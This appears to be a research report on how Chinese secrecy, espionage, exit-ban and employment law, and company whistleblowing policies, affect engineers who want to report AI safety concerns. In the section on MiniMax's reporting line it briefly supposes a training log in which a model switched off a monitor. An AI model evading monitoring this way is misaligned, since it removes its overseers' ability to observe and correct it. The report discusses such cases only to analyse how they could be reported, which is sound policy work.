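Someone who warns of an AI risk may also be accused of spreading rumours. Under Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, police can detain people for up to 10 days for disturbing public order by deliberately spreading rumours or raising false alarms. The police impose this penalty without a trial, although the person can challenge it afterwards.

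The criminal offence in Article 291a is narrower. It applies only to someone who invents, or knowingly spreads, false information about a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency, and seriously disturbs public order. An engineer who says a model could help someone start an epidemic isn't claiming that one has begun, but police might still treat the statement as a false report of danger if they thought the engineer had made it up.

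A true statement is not a rumour, but the engineer's best proof that the post is true is the internal test report, and publishing it would disclose a trade secret. An engineer who posts only a vague warning avoids disclosing the secret but can't easily show that the warning is accurate. Predictions are even harder to defend, because nobody can prove in advance that a model will cause harm. Officials can also wrongly judge a statement to be false, as Wuhan police did when they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang over an early warning about Covid-19.

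A post that names somebody can lead to a defamation case. A manager accused of altering a risk rating, for example, can bring a criminal case under Article 246, but has to show that the engineer invented the facts and that the circumstances were serious. Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, online defamation counts as serious once the post gets 5,000 views or 500 shares, and a popular post can pass both thresholds within an hour. Article 221 protects companies from invented claims that cause major losses, but neither article punishes an accurate account.

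Companies can also sue for damage to their reputation under the Civil Code. Article 1025 of the Code, in force since 2021, protects people who report news or scrutinise others' conduct in the public interest, unless they invent or distort facts, fail to check serious claims from others, or use insulting language. This could help an engineer or a journalist defend such a suit, but it wouldn't excuse a breach of trade-secret law.

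A platform may remove the post before a court considers any of these questions. Under Article 34 of the State Secrets Law, a platform that finds a suspected leak of state secrets must immediately stop its transmission, save the records and notify the authorities. Because suspicion is enough to trigger these duties, moderators have good reason to remove a frightening post about an unreleased model before anyone has determined whether it contains a secret.

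### Telling a foreigner

Article 111 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) is the most serious threat to someone who sends safety information abroad. It covers anyone who illegally provides "state secrets or intelligence" to an organisation, institution or individual overseas. The recipient need not be a spy, and the sender need not be paid. The Chinese term for "overseas" normally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so a journalist in Hong Kong counts as an overseas recipient.

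The word "intelligence" matters most here because it covers information that nobody has classified. Private companies have no power to classify information, which would otherwise protect their staff. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), in force since January 2001, defines intelligence as matters that concern the nation's security and interests and that are not public, or should not be public under the relevant rules. Article 5 also allows a conviction for supplying unmarked state secrets if the person knew or should have known that the material concerned national security.

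The pathogen result easily meets the second half of the definition because it is unpublished. Prosecutors could argue that it also meets the first half, because Chinese officials treat both AI and biosecurity as parts of national security. The engineer's motive could help them, since someone who writes to a foreign institute that a model threatens millions of lives will struggle to claim later that the information had nothing to do with security. A test showing that a chatbot flatters its users would be a much weaker basis for a charge.

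The court's interpretation links the sentence to the classification and the harm:

- Up to five years, or a lighter penalty such as short-term custody, for intelligence or a state secret at the lowest level
- Five to 10 years for one secret at the middle level, at least three at the lowest level, or serious harm from either secrets or intelligence
- At least 10 years or life for a top secret, at least three secrets at the middle level, or especially serious harm

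Article 113 of the Criminal Law allows the death penalty if the harm is extremely serious. An engineer who described one unclassified test result would most plausibly face the lowest sentencing range, though a court could find that the disclosure caused greater harm.

Sending the material to a foreigner online counts as supplying it. Publishing state secrets openly on the internet is covered by a different article under the interpretation, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The interpretation has no equivalent rule for publishing intelligence that isn't a state secret. A public post could therefore be legally safer than an email to one foreign expert, although far more people would read it. A prosecutor could still argue that posting on a foreign platform supplies the information to foreigners.

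A case from Shanghai suggests that private-sector data can count as "intelligence" under Article 111 even if it doesn't come from a government file. In 2022 Chinese state media reported that employees of an information technology company had measured radio signals along railway lines for a foreign client. The authorities assessed the data as intelligence and arrested employees on suspicion of supplying it abroad. The case differs considerably from a safety warning, because the company gathered the data for a paying client.

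The Counter-Espionage Law covers more than state secrets and intelligence. Its definition of espionage also includes supplying other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. This kind of espionage must involve a foreign organisation or individual, either directly or through collusion with a Chinese person. An engineer who answers an overseas researcher's questions about a dangerous model could therefore be covered, but one who reports the same facts to the CAC, with no foreigner involved, would not be. If the act isn't serious enough to be a crime, the authorities can still detain the person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 50,000 yuan, or more if they profited.

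Even a result that has nothing to do with national security may be a trade secret. Article 219a of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides trade secrets to a foreign organisation or individual. Wininger compares it to America's Economic Espionage Act. Unlike Article 219, it doesn't require serious circumstances for the basic offence. An engineer who sends a foreign journalist an internal evaluation would find this charge much harder to dispute than an espionage charge, because prosecutors need only show that the document was a trade secret and that the engineer had no right to share it.

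The Data Security Law adds a narrower restriction. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It doesn't cover giving data to journalists or university researchers, and it probably doesn't cover giving data to a technical institute that only tests models. But the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, might count as a law enforcement agency. A company that breaches the article can be fined up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious.

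Exporting "important data" also requires a CAC security assessment. Under rules from March 2024, companies only have to treat data as important for this purpose if the authorities have told them it is, or have published a description that includes it. Most safety-test results probably don't qualify today. Logs that contain users' conversations can fall under separate rules on personal information.

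None of these laws stops a Chinese engineer from discussing published findings with a foreigner. Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 and the model's weights are both public, so an engineer can normally explain the results or help a foreign tester understand the model without revealing anything secret. The risk begins if the engineer draws on unpublished logs to do so.

### Could the danger itself be a defence?

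The State Secrets Law contains no exception for disclosure in the public interest. Article 4 requires publication of information that other laws require to be public, but no Chinese law yet requires developers to publish dangerous test results. Officials who improperly classify information can face discipline if the consequences are serious, but this doesn't excuse an employee who leaked the information.

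Article 21 of the Criminal Law provides a general defence of necessity. A person who causes harm is not criminally liable if they had no other way to protect the state, the public or another person from a danger that is already occurring. An engineer could try this defence if managers were about to release a model's weights that night and no official would answer. It would be hard to establish, because the danger must already be occurring, and a model's ability to help a future attacker may never lead to harm. A prosecutor could also argue that the engineer should have called one of the available hotlines.

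A court might be more lenient with an engineer who goes to a regulator first and says no more than the warning requires. Taking these steps doesn't give the engineer a right to disclose the information abroad if the regulator does nothing.

### What foreign auditors and researchers may ask

Two State Council orders from April 2026 affect the people who might ask a Chinese insider for information. Order 834, on industrial and supply chain security, took effect on 7 April. Article 13 forbids supply-chain investigations and information collection in China that violate "relevant state provisions". Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define these terms. The firm thinks they could cover questionnaires, audits and site inspections, and advises foreign companies to expect scrutiny of any structured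 data collection about a Chinese counterparty's supply chain, especially if they share the data across borders or use it to comply with foreign rules.

The consequences for AI safety work have to be inferred. A foreign auditor who asks which chips trained a model, how many the developer owns and who supplied them is quite possibly investigating a supply chain, while one who asks how the model responds to dangerous prompts is not obviously doing so. But an inspector would need to ask those chip questions, among others, to check compliance with a limit on computing power. Testing downloaded weights outside China should be much safer, because it doesn't involve collecting information inside the country.

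Order 835, published on 13 April, deals with foreign governments that apply their laws to conduct in China. Under Article 6 of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026), officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations, and they may weigh other relevant factors. If they find the measure improper, the Ministry of Justice can announce this, and nobody may carry it out or help to. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to cooperate within a specified scope.

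On 19 August 2026, the ministry used the order against the EU, which was investigating the e-commerce company JD.com under its foreign subsidy rules. The ministry found the EU's cross-border inquiries into Chinese entities improper and banned assistance with them, effective immediately. A spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

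The announcement doesn't concern AI, but the EU's AI Act also allows officials to demand information from developers of general-purpose models. If the European AI Office asked a Chinese developer for its internal test logs, the ministry could object on similar grounds. After such an announcement, an employee who secretly sent the logs to the Office could be breaking Article 6's ban on assisting improper measures, as well as the secrecy laws. Before an announcement, the employee would have to guess whether the ban applied, because the wording of Article 6 leaves it unclear whether the ban starts only when the ministry publishes its finding.

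Order 835 is less likely to apply to an independent foreign researcher, because a university asking for an interview is not exercising a state's jurisdiction. It would more plausibly apply if the researcher were collecting evidence for a foreign regulator. The safest arrangement under both orders would be a test that the Chinese developer commissions and the authorities have approved, but the developer would then control much of what the researcher sees.

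### The security minister's six AI risks

The way the MSS thinks about AI gives some idea of how its officers might interpret "national security". In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's journal that listed six major risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, summarised them:

- Threats to political, institutional and ideological security, including AI-generated rumours
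- Cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of a "disruptive upgrade" in capabilities
- Espionage and data leaks
- American technology controls and alleged monopolistic practices
- Algorithmic decision-making in "social governance"
- AI's effect on military operations

Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China. Chen opens the essay by calling for faster work on a system to prevent and control AI security risks and by treating security as the baseline requirement for development (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

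The MSS might well want to hear from an engineer who finds that a model helps people attack power grids, since this is close to Chen's concerns about cyberattacks. But this list also includes leaks and political rumours, and officials could apply either label to an unauthorised disclosure. They could therefore treat the engineer's message as a risk in itself if the engineer posts it online or sends it abroad, even if they would have accepted it as evidence of a risk had it gone to the ministry.

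The six risks in Martin's summary do not include loss of control over AI. The CAC named loss of control a core risk in a new governance framework a day after Chen's article appeared, but the framework is guidance and creates no right to disclose anything.

### Espionage and vague laws

Chinese officials justify strict secrecy laws by pointing to foreign spying and theft. The concern is reasonable, because a frontier model's weights can be very valuable and one employee can copy them. *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024) presented the official case a year after the revised law took effect. It reported that state security agencies had stopped several foreign operations, including one they attributed to Britain's MI6. Observers quoted in the state-run Global Times called the revision an urgent necessity.

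Theft between Chinese companies is also a problem. In 2025 a Shanghai court convicted 14 people of infringing Huawei's trade secrets in chip technology. The case centred on Zunpai, a start-up founded by former Huawei engineers, and the defendants wanted to build a competing product. The case suggests that Chinese courts will imprison chip engineers for taking an employer's technology, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat an engineer who revealed a danger and gained nothing. Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors, so even if no such prosecution has been reported, one may have taken place.

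Critics object mainly to the vague terms. NCSC, the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that the Counter-Espionage Law's ambiguities could make any document or data relevant to Chinese national security, and create legal risks for journalists, academics and researchers. NCSC is not a neutral source on Chinese counter-espionage, but the text of the law supports its point. An engineer can look for a classification mark, but there is no similar check for whether an unmarked paragraph about a model's behaviour "relates to national security and interests".

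This uncertainty probably deters far more people than the courts punish. A cautious engineer may stay silent if a conviction is merely possible, and the company's lawyers have a strong incentive to say that it is. The state could reduce the problem without weakening its protection of model weights. It could publish a list of safety findings that staff may discuss with foreign experts, or state that a brief warning about a dangerous capability isn't intelligence if it leaves out the technical details.

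The MSS has instead publicised the benefits of confessing early. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) described a researcher surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a classified project in China as a doctoral student and then took a postdoctoral post abroad. A man there who claimed to manage projects for an investment consultancy offered Zhang dinners, gifts and trips, then well-paid consulting work. Zhang accepted the assignments because they concerned academic topics in Zhang's field. After joining a defence institute in China, Zhang realised that the work had revealed details of Chinese research projects. Zhang reported this voluntarily and avoided prosecution.

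Zhang's access to classified work makes the case much more serious than an ordinary conversation about AI safety. But an engineer who has already discussed a worrying test with a foreign researcher could conclude from it that they should report the conversation to the MSS before a colleague does. The foreign researcher has to assume that a frightened Chinese contact may hand over their entire correspondence.

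## Can Chinese AI researchers take a concern abroad?

Messages to a foreign researcher leave a record, so an engineer with a serious concern may prefer to raise it in person, perhaps at a conference in Singapore or London. Many Chinese AI staff can probably still make that trip, but news reports based on unnamed sources suggest that some leading people at private AI companies now need official approval to travel. Since September 2026, a State Council order has also let the government bar people who break its rules on technology trade from leaving China.

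### State Council Order 841

Premier Li Qiang signed the order, which took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of the order's 19 articles cover other matters, such as travel warnings, foreigners' visas and the agencies that handle visa paperwork. The order ranks below the Exit and Entry Administration Law, a statute in force since July 2013.

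Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism translation, 2026) gives three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. One applies to people detained for document fraud or illegal border crossing, and the other two matter more to AI staff.

The technology ground for an exit ban covers citizens who violate export-control, technology-trade or "other regulations" in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The Ministry of Commerce or another central department decides whether to impose the ban. Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that it has no fixed time limit.

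Officials said that some people had illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving China, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). A safety warning is not obviously a technology transfer, but it can include one. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, advise companies to consider whether even a spoken conversation could transfer controlled technology. An engineer who tells a foreign colleague that a model gives good advice on pathogens probably transfers no controlled technology. If the colleague then asks how the team trained the model or removed its safeguards, an honest answer comes much closer to a transfer.

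The other ground covers unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests. A central department can impose this ban, as can the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts. The ban lasts six months to three years from the person's return to China.

The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that this process involves no court, charge or defence. It warns that an embassy's report could lead officials to treat an interview as a threat to national security, and that the person interviewed may only find out after returning to China. The text requires an unlawful act, so an ordinary interview shouldn't qualify. But giving a foreign journalist unpublished test results may well break the secrecy laws, and Article 4 lets officials act without a trial if they believe it does.

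Under Article 6, the deciding authority must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. The authority can withhold this notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. That exception could cover a large share of cases involving AI staff.

The order doesn't list the ways to challenge a ban. The usual remedies against an official decision in China are administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision, and a lawsuit against the authority that made it. Neither helps people who don't know they are under a ban. An engineer who learns of the ban at the airport will miss their conference even if a later challenge succeeds.

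Article 3 creates a smaller risk. Immigration officers may ask travellers why they are travelling, demand documents or electronic data, and refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. They could therefore stop an engineer who claims to be going on holiday but plans to meet a safety researcher.

Nobody outside the government can yet say how widely officials will use these powers. On the day the order took effect, The New Indian Express carried an AFP story, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), in which Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would only know "after there are cases of implementation".

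### From travel advice to travel approval

For years, China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Reports about private AI companies began in early 2025, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that the authorities had advised, but not ordered, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials reportedly feared that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire Chinese intellectual property, and that the US might detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage.

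In March 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, press reports said that some of the company's staff had begun handing it their passports, reportedly because their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. According to The Next Web, companies sometimes present such arrangements as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. An employee who wants the passport back may therefore not know whether the manager can return it.

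Chinese authorities then barred two co-founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, and the authorities were investigating its sale to the American company Meta for about $2 billion. CISTEC dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026. In April, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale, and Meta has since begun separating the two companies' operations and data systems, as Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) reported.

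The Manus bans were a response to a particular deal. A Bloomberg story of 26 May 2026, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), described broader travel restrictions. According to people familiar with the matter, government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their travel plans. Officials chose people by how critical they considered them to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

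On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the story, says that two sources described agencies telling several specialists about this, and that Beijing planned to extend the list over time. Newtalk, citing the same report, says that the measures were not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether they applied to the families of everyone on the list.

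Bloomberg's main claims about approval all rest on unnamed sources, and the dozens of outlets repeating them are not independent confirmation. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that MIIT, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Newtalk noted that the government had not publicly confirmed the rule on relatives by 1 October either.

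Still, the reports are fairly specific and fit what happened to the Manus founders, so some leading AI staff probably need approval to travel abroad, though how many is unknown. The evidence that many companies now collect passports is weaker. The Next Web attributes this claim to Bloomberg's May story, but the text in ThePrint mentions only state-owned enterprises holding passports.

### A narrow order and a wider practice

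Song and Guan write that the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that Order 841 creates no new general system of exit approval. Their account and the account of officials listing people by their importance to Chinese AI can both be right, though they seem to conflict.

| | Ban for technology violations | Ban after offences abroad | Reported travel approval |
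|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Order 841, Article 4 | Order 841, Article 4 | No published rule; Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Who is affected | Citizens who broke technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Citizens who broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | People whom officials consider strategically important, and some of their relatives |
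| Who decides | The Ministry of Commerce or another central department | A central department or the home province's government | "Relevant authorities" |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Six months to three years after return | Not reported |
| Written notice | Yes, with exceptions for security and criminal investigations | The same | Not reported |

Song and Guan distinguish approval requirements from exit bans for public officials, whose employers may control their travel and keep their passports. Employers normally handle violations of these rules internally, and border officers can enforce an exit ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one and notified them. If private AI companies work in a similar way, an engineer whose company holds their passport can't travel abroad even though no authority has banned the trip. Another engineer might still have a passport but stay in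 China because an official has told them to ask first.

The government also has an older and broader power under Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law. A citizen may not leave China if a central department decides that the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the citizen has broken no rule. A department could therefore stop an engineer from leaving because of what the engineer knows, which in practice comes close to a ban based on occupation. Another Han Kun note describes the grounds in Order 841 as additions to those in Article 12, so the older power remains available.

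CISTEC reads Order 841 more broadly than Song and Guan do, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if the person broke no specific export-control law. Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, because the technology ground in Article 4 requires a violation. The disagreement may not matter much to an engineer, since Article 12(5) already allows such bans.

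The dates also suggest that the order did not create the approval requirement. Bloomberg reported the requirement in May, about two months before the State Council published the order, and the authorities had stopped the Manus founders even earlier. The order is an even weaker basis for restricting relatives, because Article 4 does not cover a spouse who has broken no rule. Officials could invoke Article 12(5) if they decided that the spouse's own trip endangered national security. They may also be relying on internal instructions or on people's reluctance to refuse.

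### What foreigners no longer hear

Who is on the list matters more for safety information than how many people are on it. If officials choose the people most critical to Chinese AI, the list will include many of those who know what happened during a frontier training run. A junior engineer who ran one alarming test may still be free to travel, but can describe only that test. The head of research, who could put the test in context, is more likely to need permission to travel.

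The approval process also lets officials question researchers before a trip. An honest application might have to name the conference, the host and perhaps the people the researcher plans to meet. Applying to attend a workshop on dangerous capabilities draws officials' attention to the researcher's interest in the subject, and a refusal could count against them in later applications. A cautious researcher may therefore not apply, and nobody would record that as a restriction.

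Conferences are useful partly because people say things there that they would not put in a paper. A Chinese researcher might mention over dinner that a benchmark gives misleading results, or that most labs skip a particular test. Such a remark may not reveal a secret, but it shows foreign colleagues where to look. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a scholar named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the effect of tighter controls on both sides: "What stops moving is the tacit layer".

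Li expected elite researchers, founders and executives to keep the networks and resources to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers would find it harder. The Bloomberg reports, however, suggest that the most senior people need permission to travel. If Li is also right about the younger ones, they never build the foreign contacts they might trust with a concern ten years later.

Travel limits also make it harder for engineers to speak outside China's immediate reach. An engineer abroad can meet a journalist or lawyer without sending messages through a Chinese platform, and can decide not to go back. The secrecy laws still apply to what the engineer discloses, but Chinese police can arrest an engineer in China far more easily than one in London.

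Even researchers who get permission to travel find it harder to raise a concern abroad when their family is still in China. A researcher who travels alone because a spouse and child need separate approval knows that the family will face officials if an interview appears. This pressure is much the same whatever the purpose of the rule on relatives. Newtalk relays outside speculation that the rule is meant to prevent whole families from fleeing, but no official has said so, and Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to prevent leaks of technology and sensitive information.

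Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Those who leave at 25 will be free to talk but will know little about frontier models, while those who stay long enough to learn something important may find it difficult to leave. Over time this could reduce the number of well-informed former employees living abroad, who would otherwise be among the easiest insiders for a foreign researcher to approach.

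The evidence for all these effects is indirect. Nobody seems to have counted the conference trips researchers cancelled, let alone the warnings they never gave. Other things reduce contact too. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, so some Chinese engineers who could leave have fewer places to go.

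### Contacts that remain

Chinese and foreign researchers still have plenty of contact. China produces about 23 percent of the world's AI publications, according to Stanford figures that The Next Web cites. Papers and open-weight models such as Kimi K3 reach foreign researchers without anyone having to travel, and a foreign tester can email a developer about a published result. But these contacts are a poor substitute for a private conversation about a test that a company never published.

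Official delegations can also travel, since the reported system requires approval for travel but does not ban it outright. According to a Newtalk headline, the US and China agreed to start a dialogue on superintelligence at the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Senior Chinese experts could use such meetings to talk in person with people who understand their concerns. But the government can choose the delegates, and a delegate sitting beside colleagues and officials is unlikely to reveal that a particular company altered a test.

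Chinese researchers can meet foreign scientists inside China without having to leave the country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists, met in Shanghai in July 2025. The Straits Times reported that China has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offers them generous research grants. A scientist who spends a year in a Beijing laboratory may build more trust with colleagues there than a two-day conference allows.

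Foreign visitors, however, have their own reasons to be cautious. Chong cited to AFP the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government says China held Min Zin improperly, while the Chinese government says the analyst was suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case has no known connection to AI, but a foreign safety researcher might well think of it before asking a Chinese engineer in Beijing about an unpublished test.

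## How do contracts, management and workplace norms affect speaking up?

Most concerns never reach a foreign visitor. According to CMS, employees in China who suspect misconduct usually tell their supervisor, the chief compliance officer or a company reporting line. An engineer who reports a concern this way normally breaks no secrecy law, because the information stays inside the company. But the engineer's contract affects how much they can lose if managers react badly. A reporting line also only helps if the people who read the messages can do something about an unsafe model.

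### Confidentiality clauses and non-competes

Technology companies routinely ask staff to agree to both a confidentiality clause and a non-compete. The confidentiality clause limits what employees may disclose, and can bind them after they leave for as long as the information stays secret. The non-compete stops them from joining a competitor or starting a rival business. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) explains that a non-compete can last no more than two years, and that the employer must pay the former employee every month while it applies.

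If a non-compete agreement doesn't set compensation, Chinese courts normally award 30 percent of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous 12 months. An engineer who earned 100,000 yuan a month would receive 30,000 a month. If they found no other work for the full two years, they would receive 1.68 million yuan less than if they had kept the job.

A non-compete makes losing a job much more expensive for someone who reports a danger, though it doesn't forbid the report. Under the labour ministry's guidelines, it applies after the employment contract ends, with no exception for people the company dismissed. An engineer who expects to be dismissed after reporting an altered test has to plan for up to two years away from the companies most likely to hire them. The guidelines count businesses with similar products or services as competitors, which would rule out a job on a rival developer's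 safety team but probably not one at an institute that only tests models.

Former employees may also have to report to their old company, typically about their new job. *Employment 2025* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a former employee did not make the reports that the agreement required. A labour arbitration commission treated this as a breach of the non-compete, so the person owed damages. The court of first instance agreed that the employer could stop the monthly payments, but it examined the case in more detail before deciding whether the person had broken the non-compete. An engineer who leaves quietly to join a safety organisation may therefore have to tell the old company about the move.

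The authorities have been trying to stop companies from imposing non-competes on all their staff. The ministry's guidelines, dated 4 September 2025, tell employers to identify their trade secrets first and to prefer other precautions, such as tighter access controls. Employers should exempt staff who never had access to the secrets. They should also explain beforehand why a non-compete is needed for anyone who isn't a senior manager or senior technical employee, according to HSF Kramer's *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints*, which notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. A Supreme People's Court opinion on labour disputes, in force since 1 September 2025, also covers non-competes, according to CMS's *SPC's Opinion (II) Series 1*.

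These limits helped a former livestreamer surnamed Shi, from whom a technology company had demanded 1.75 million yuan (Cao, 2025, *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause*). A Beijing court dismissed the claim and held the non-compete clause unenforceable because Shi had no managerial or technical post. An engineer who evaluates frontier models could hardly use that argument, since anyone who has read the training logs has seen trade secrets.

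Companies can fix the penalty for breaking a non-compete in advance, but they generally have to prove their loss from a breach of confidentiality alone. Non-compete penalties can be large even for people who don't build models. South China Morning Post's *Former Tencent employee ordered to pay US$167,000 for breaching non-compete pact* reports that a Beijing court ordered Chen Shuo, a former senior editor at Tencent, to pay 1.1 million yuan for joining ByteDance. Chen had worked at Tencent for two and a half years, and the non-compete lasted only six months.

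The best-known non-compete dispute in AI also involves ByteDance. Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's large-model work, joined ByteDance in 2024 for several times the pay and reportedly brought more than 10 colleagues. Alibaba then began arbitration, according to sources cited in TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024). Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) also mentions the arbitration. A rival company can offer a recruit enough money to make risking a penalty worthwhile, but a whistleblower usually has no new employer with a similar reason to pay.

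### Shares that staff could lose

Employees paid partly in shares have more to lose by speaking up. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records $24.0 million in share-based pay for 2025, up from $6.8 million a year earlier, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. Employees usually earn the right to such awards over several years, and those who leave early normally lose whatever they haven't yet earned. Many share plans also let the company cancel more of an award if it dismisses someone for misconduct, which can include a breach of confidentiality.

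Unvested shares can discourage an engineer from speaking up even if nobody threatens them. The engineer can see how much will vest next spring and decide to wait until then, but the company may have released the model by that time. Colleagues who could confirm the report probably hold shares too, and a safety scandal would reduce the shares' value.

People who have already left have less to lose by speaking up, because they can't be dismissed and have already given up any unvested shares. There are quite a few of them. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) counts 445 departures during 2025, and 937 employees at year end. Former employees may still depend on monthly non-compete payments, though, and the secrecy laws apply to them as much as before. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, as new models replace the ones they worked on.

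### Hong Kong's rule on whistleblowing policies

MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, which brought them under the exchange's corporate governance code. Under provision D.2.6, as reproduced in MinterEllison's *Whistleblowing* (2024), a listed company should have a system for employees, customers and suppliers to raise concerns, confidentially and anonymously, with the audit committee or another committee made up mostly of independent directors. Companies must state every year whether they comply with the code and explain any departure. The provision applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2022, according to HKEX's *Review of Corporate Governance Code*.

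The provision covers "possible improprieties in any matter related to the issuer", which is broad enough to include an altered safety test, even if altering it broke no law. It fits less well if the test result is accurate, everybody has read it, and the managers have decided to release the model anyway, because an engineer would then have to argue that the decision itself was improper.

HKEX's *Corporate Governance Guide for Boards and Directors* (2026) advises companies to give practical examples of major and minor misconduct in their whistleblowing policies, state how much evidence they expect, and publish the policies on their websites. It says a company may also need a sufficiently senior and independent person to handle reports about top managers. An AI developer could easily include a falsified evaluation among its examples. But the guide covers whistleblowing and anti-corruption together,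 and the outside agency it mentions as a recipient of reports is Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, so a company that follows it closely will probably end up with a policy designed for bribery.

### What MiniMax and Zhipu tell their staff

The two companies' 2026 filings describe rather different reporting lines.

| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | "Financial, compliance, and other matters", including improper, illegal or fraudulent conduct | Bribery and corruption |
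| Who receives it | A supervisor or the internal control team, or the head of the audit committee if there is a conflict of interest | The Sunshine Management Committee, which consists of senior managers |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | None mentioned | Cash for real-name reports with verified key evidence |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, including dismissal, demotion and harassment | Promises protection, without details |
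| Reports to regulators | Allowed under the policy, whatever a confidentiality agreement says | Not mentioned |
| AI safety | Not named, but "other matters" could include it | Not named |

Suppose an engineer at MiniMax finds a training log in which a model switched off a monitor, and wants to report it anonymously. MiniMax says it has hotlines and email addresses for reports, but the only contact detail it gives is the postal address of its Shanghai headquarters. The internal control team would open the letter and classify it. The audit committee guides investigations of important matters (MiniMax's example is accounting and auditing), and designated staff follow up on the rest.

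The internal control team might not realise that a few lines in a log are important. If it needed technical advice, the obvious choice would be the managers who ran the training. The company promises to do its best to keep the engineer's identity confidential, unless the law or the investigation requires otherwise. But the managers know which few people had access to the log, so they might guess who reported it, as they might with a report to the state.

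MiniMax's policy on regulators is better than this. Its annual report says that confidentiality agreements don't restrict lawful reports to regulators, so the company would find it very hard to sue an engineer for breach of confidentiality over such a report to the CAC. The promise doesn't cover journalists or foreign researchers, and no company can exempt its staff from the criminal law. Because MiniMax is listed in Hong Kong, the securities regulator there would be a natural place to report that the company had misled investors about safety, but mainland secrecy law normally treats Hong Kong as overseas.

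Zhipu's reporting line is less suited to AI safety concerns. The company describes it only in connection with commercial bribery and corruption, and the senior managers who receive the emails may have approved the model in question. Under the Hong Kong code, concerns should go to a committee made up mostly of independent directors. Zhipu's audit committee supervises the whole anti-corruption system, but the arrangement seems to fall short of the code unless staff can also write to that committee directly.

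Zhipu employees can also raise concerns less formally by scanning a QR code to join a group chat, talking to a "Chief Service Officer", or putting an anonymous note in a suggestion box. The boxes are in the toilets on each floor, presumably so that nobody can see who uses them. They seem intended for complaints about office life, and one of the company's improvements in 2025 was getting rid of the smell of leftover dinners. An engineer could still leave a note about a model, and somebody would at least read it.

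Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have older integrity departments, known mainly for catching staff who take bribes. An investigator who is good at tracing payments to a supplier may not know what to do with an evaluation of biological risks.

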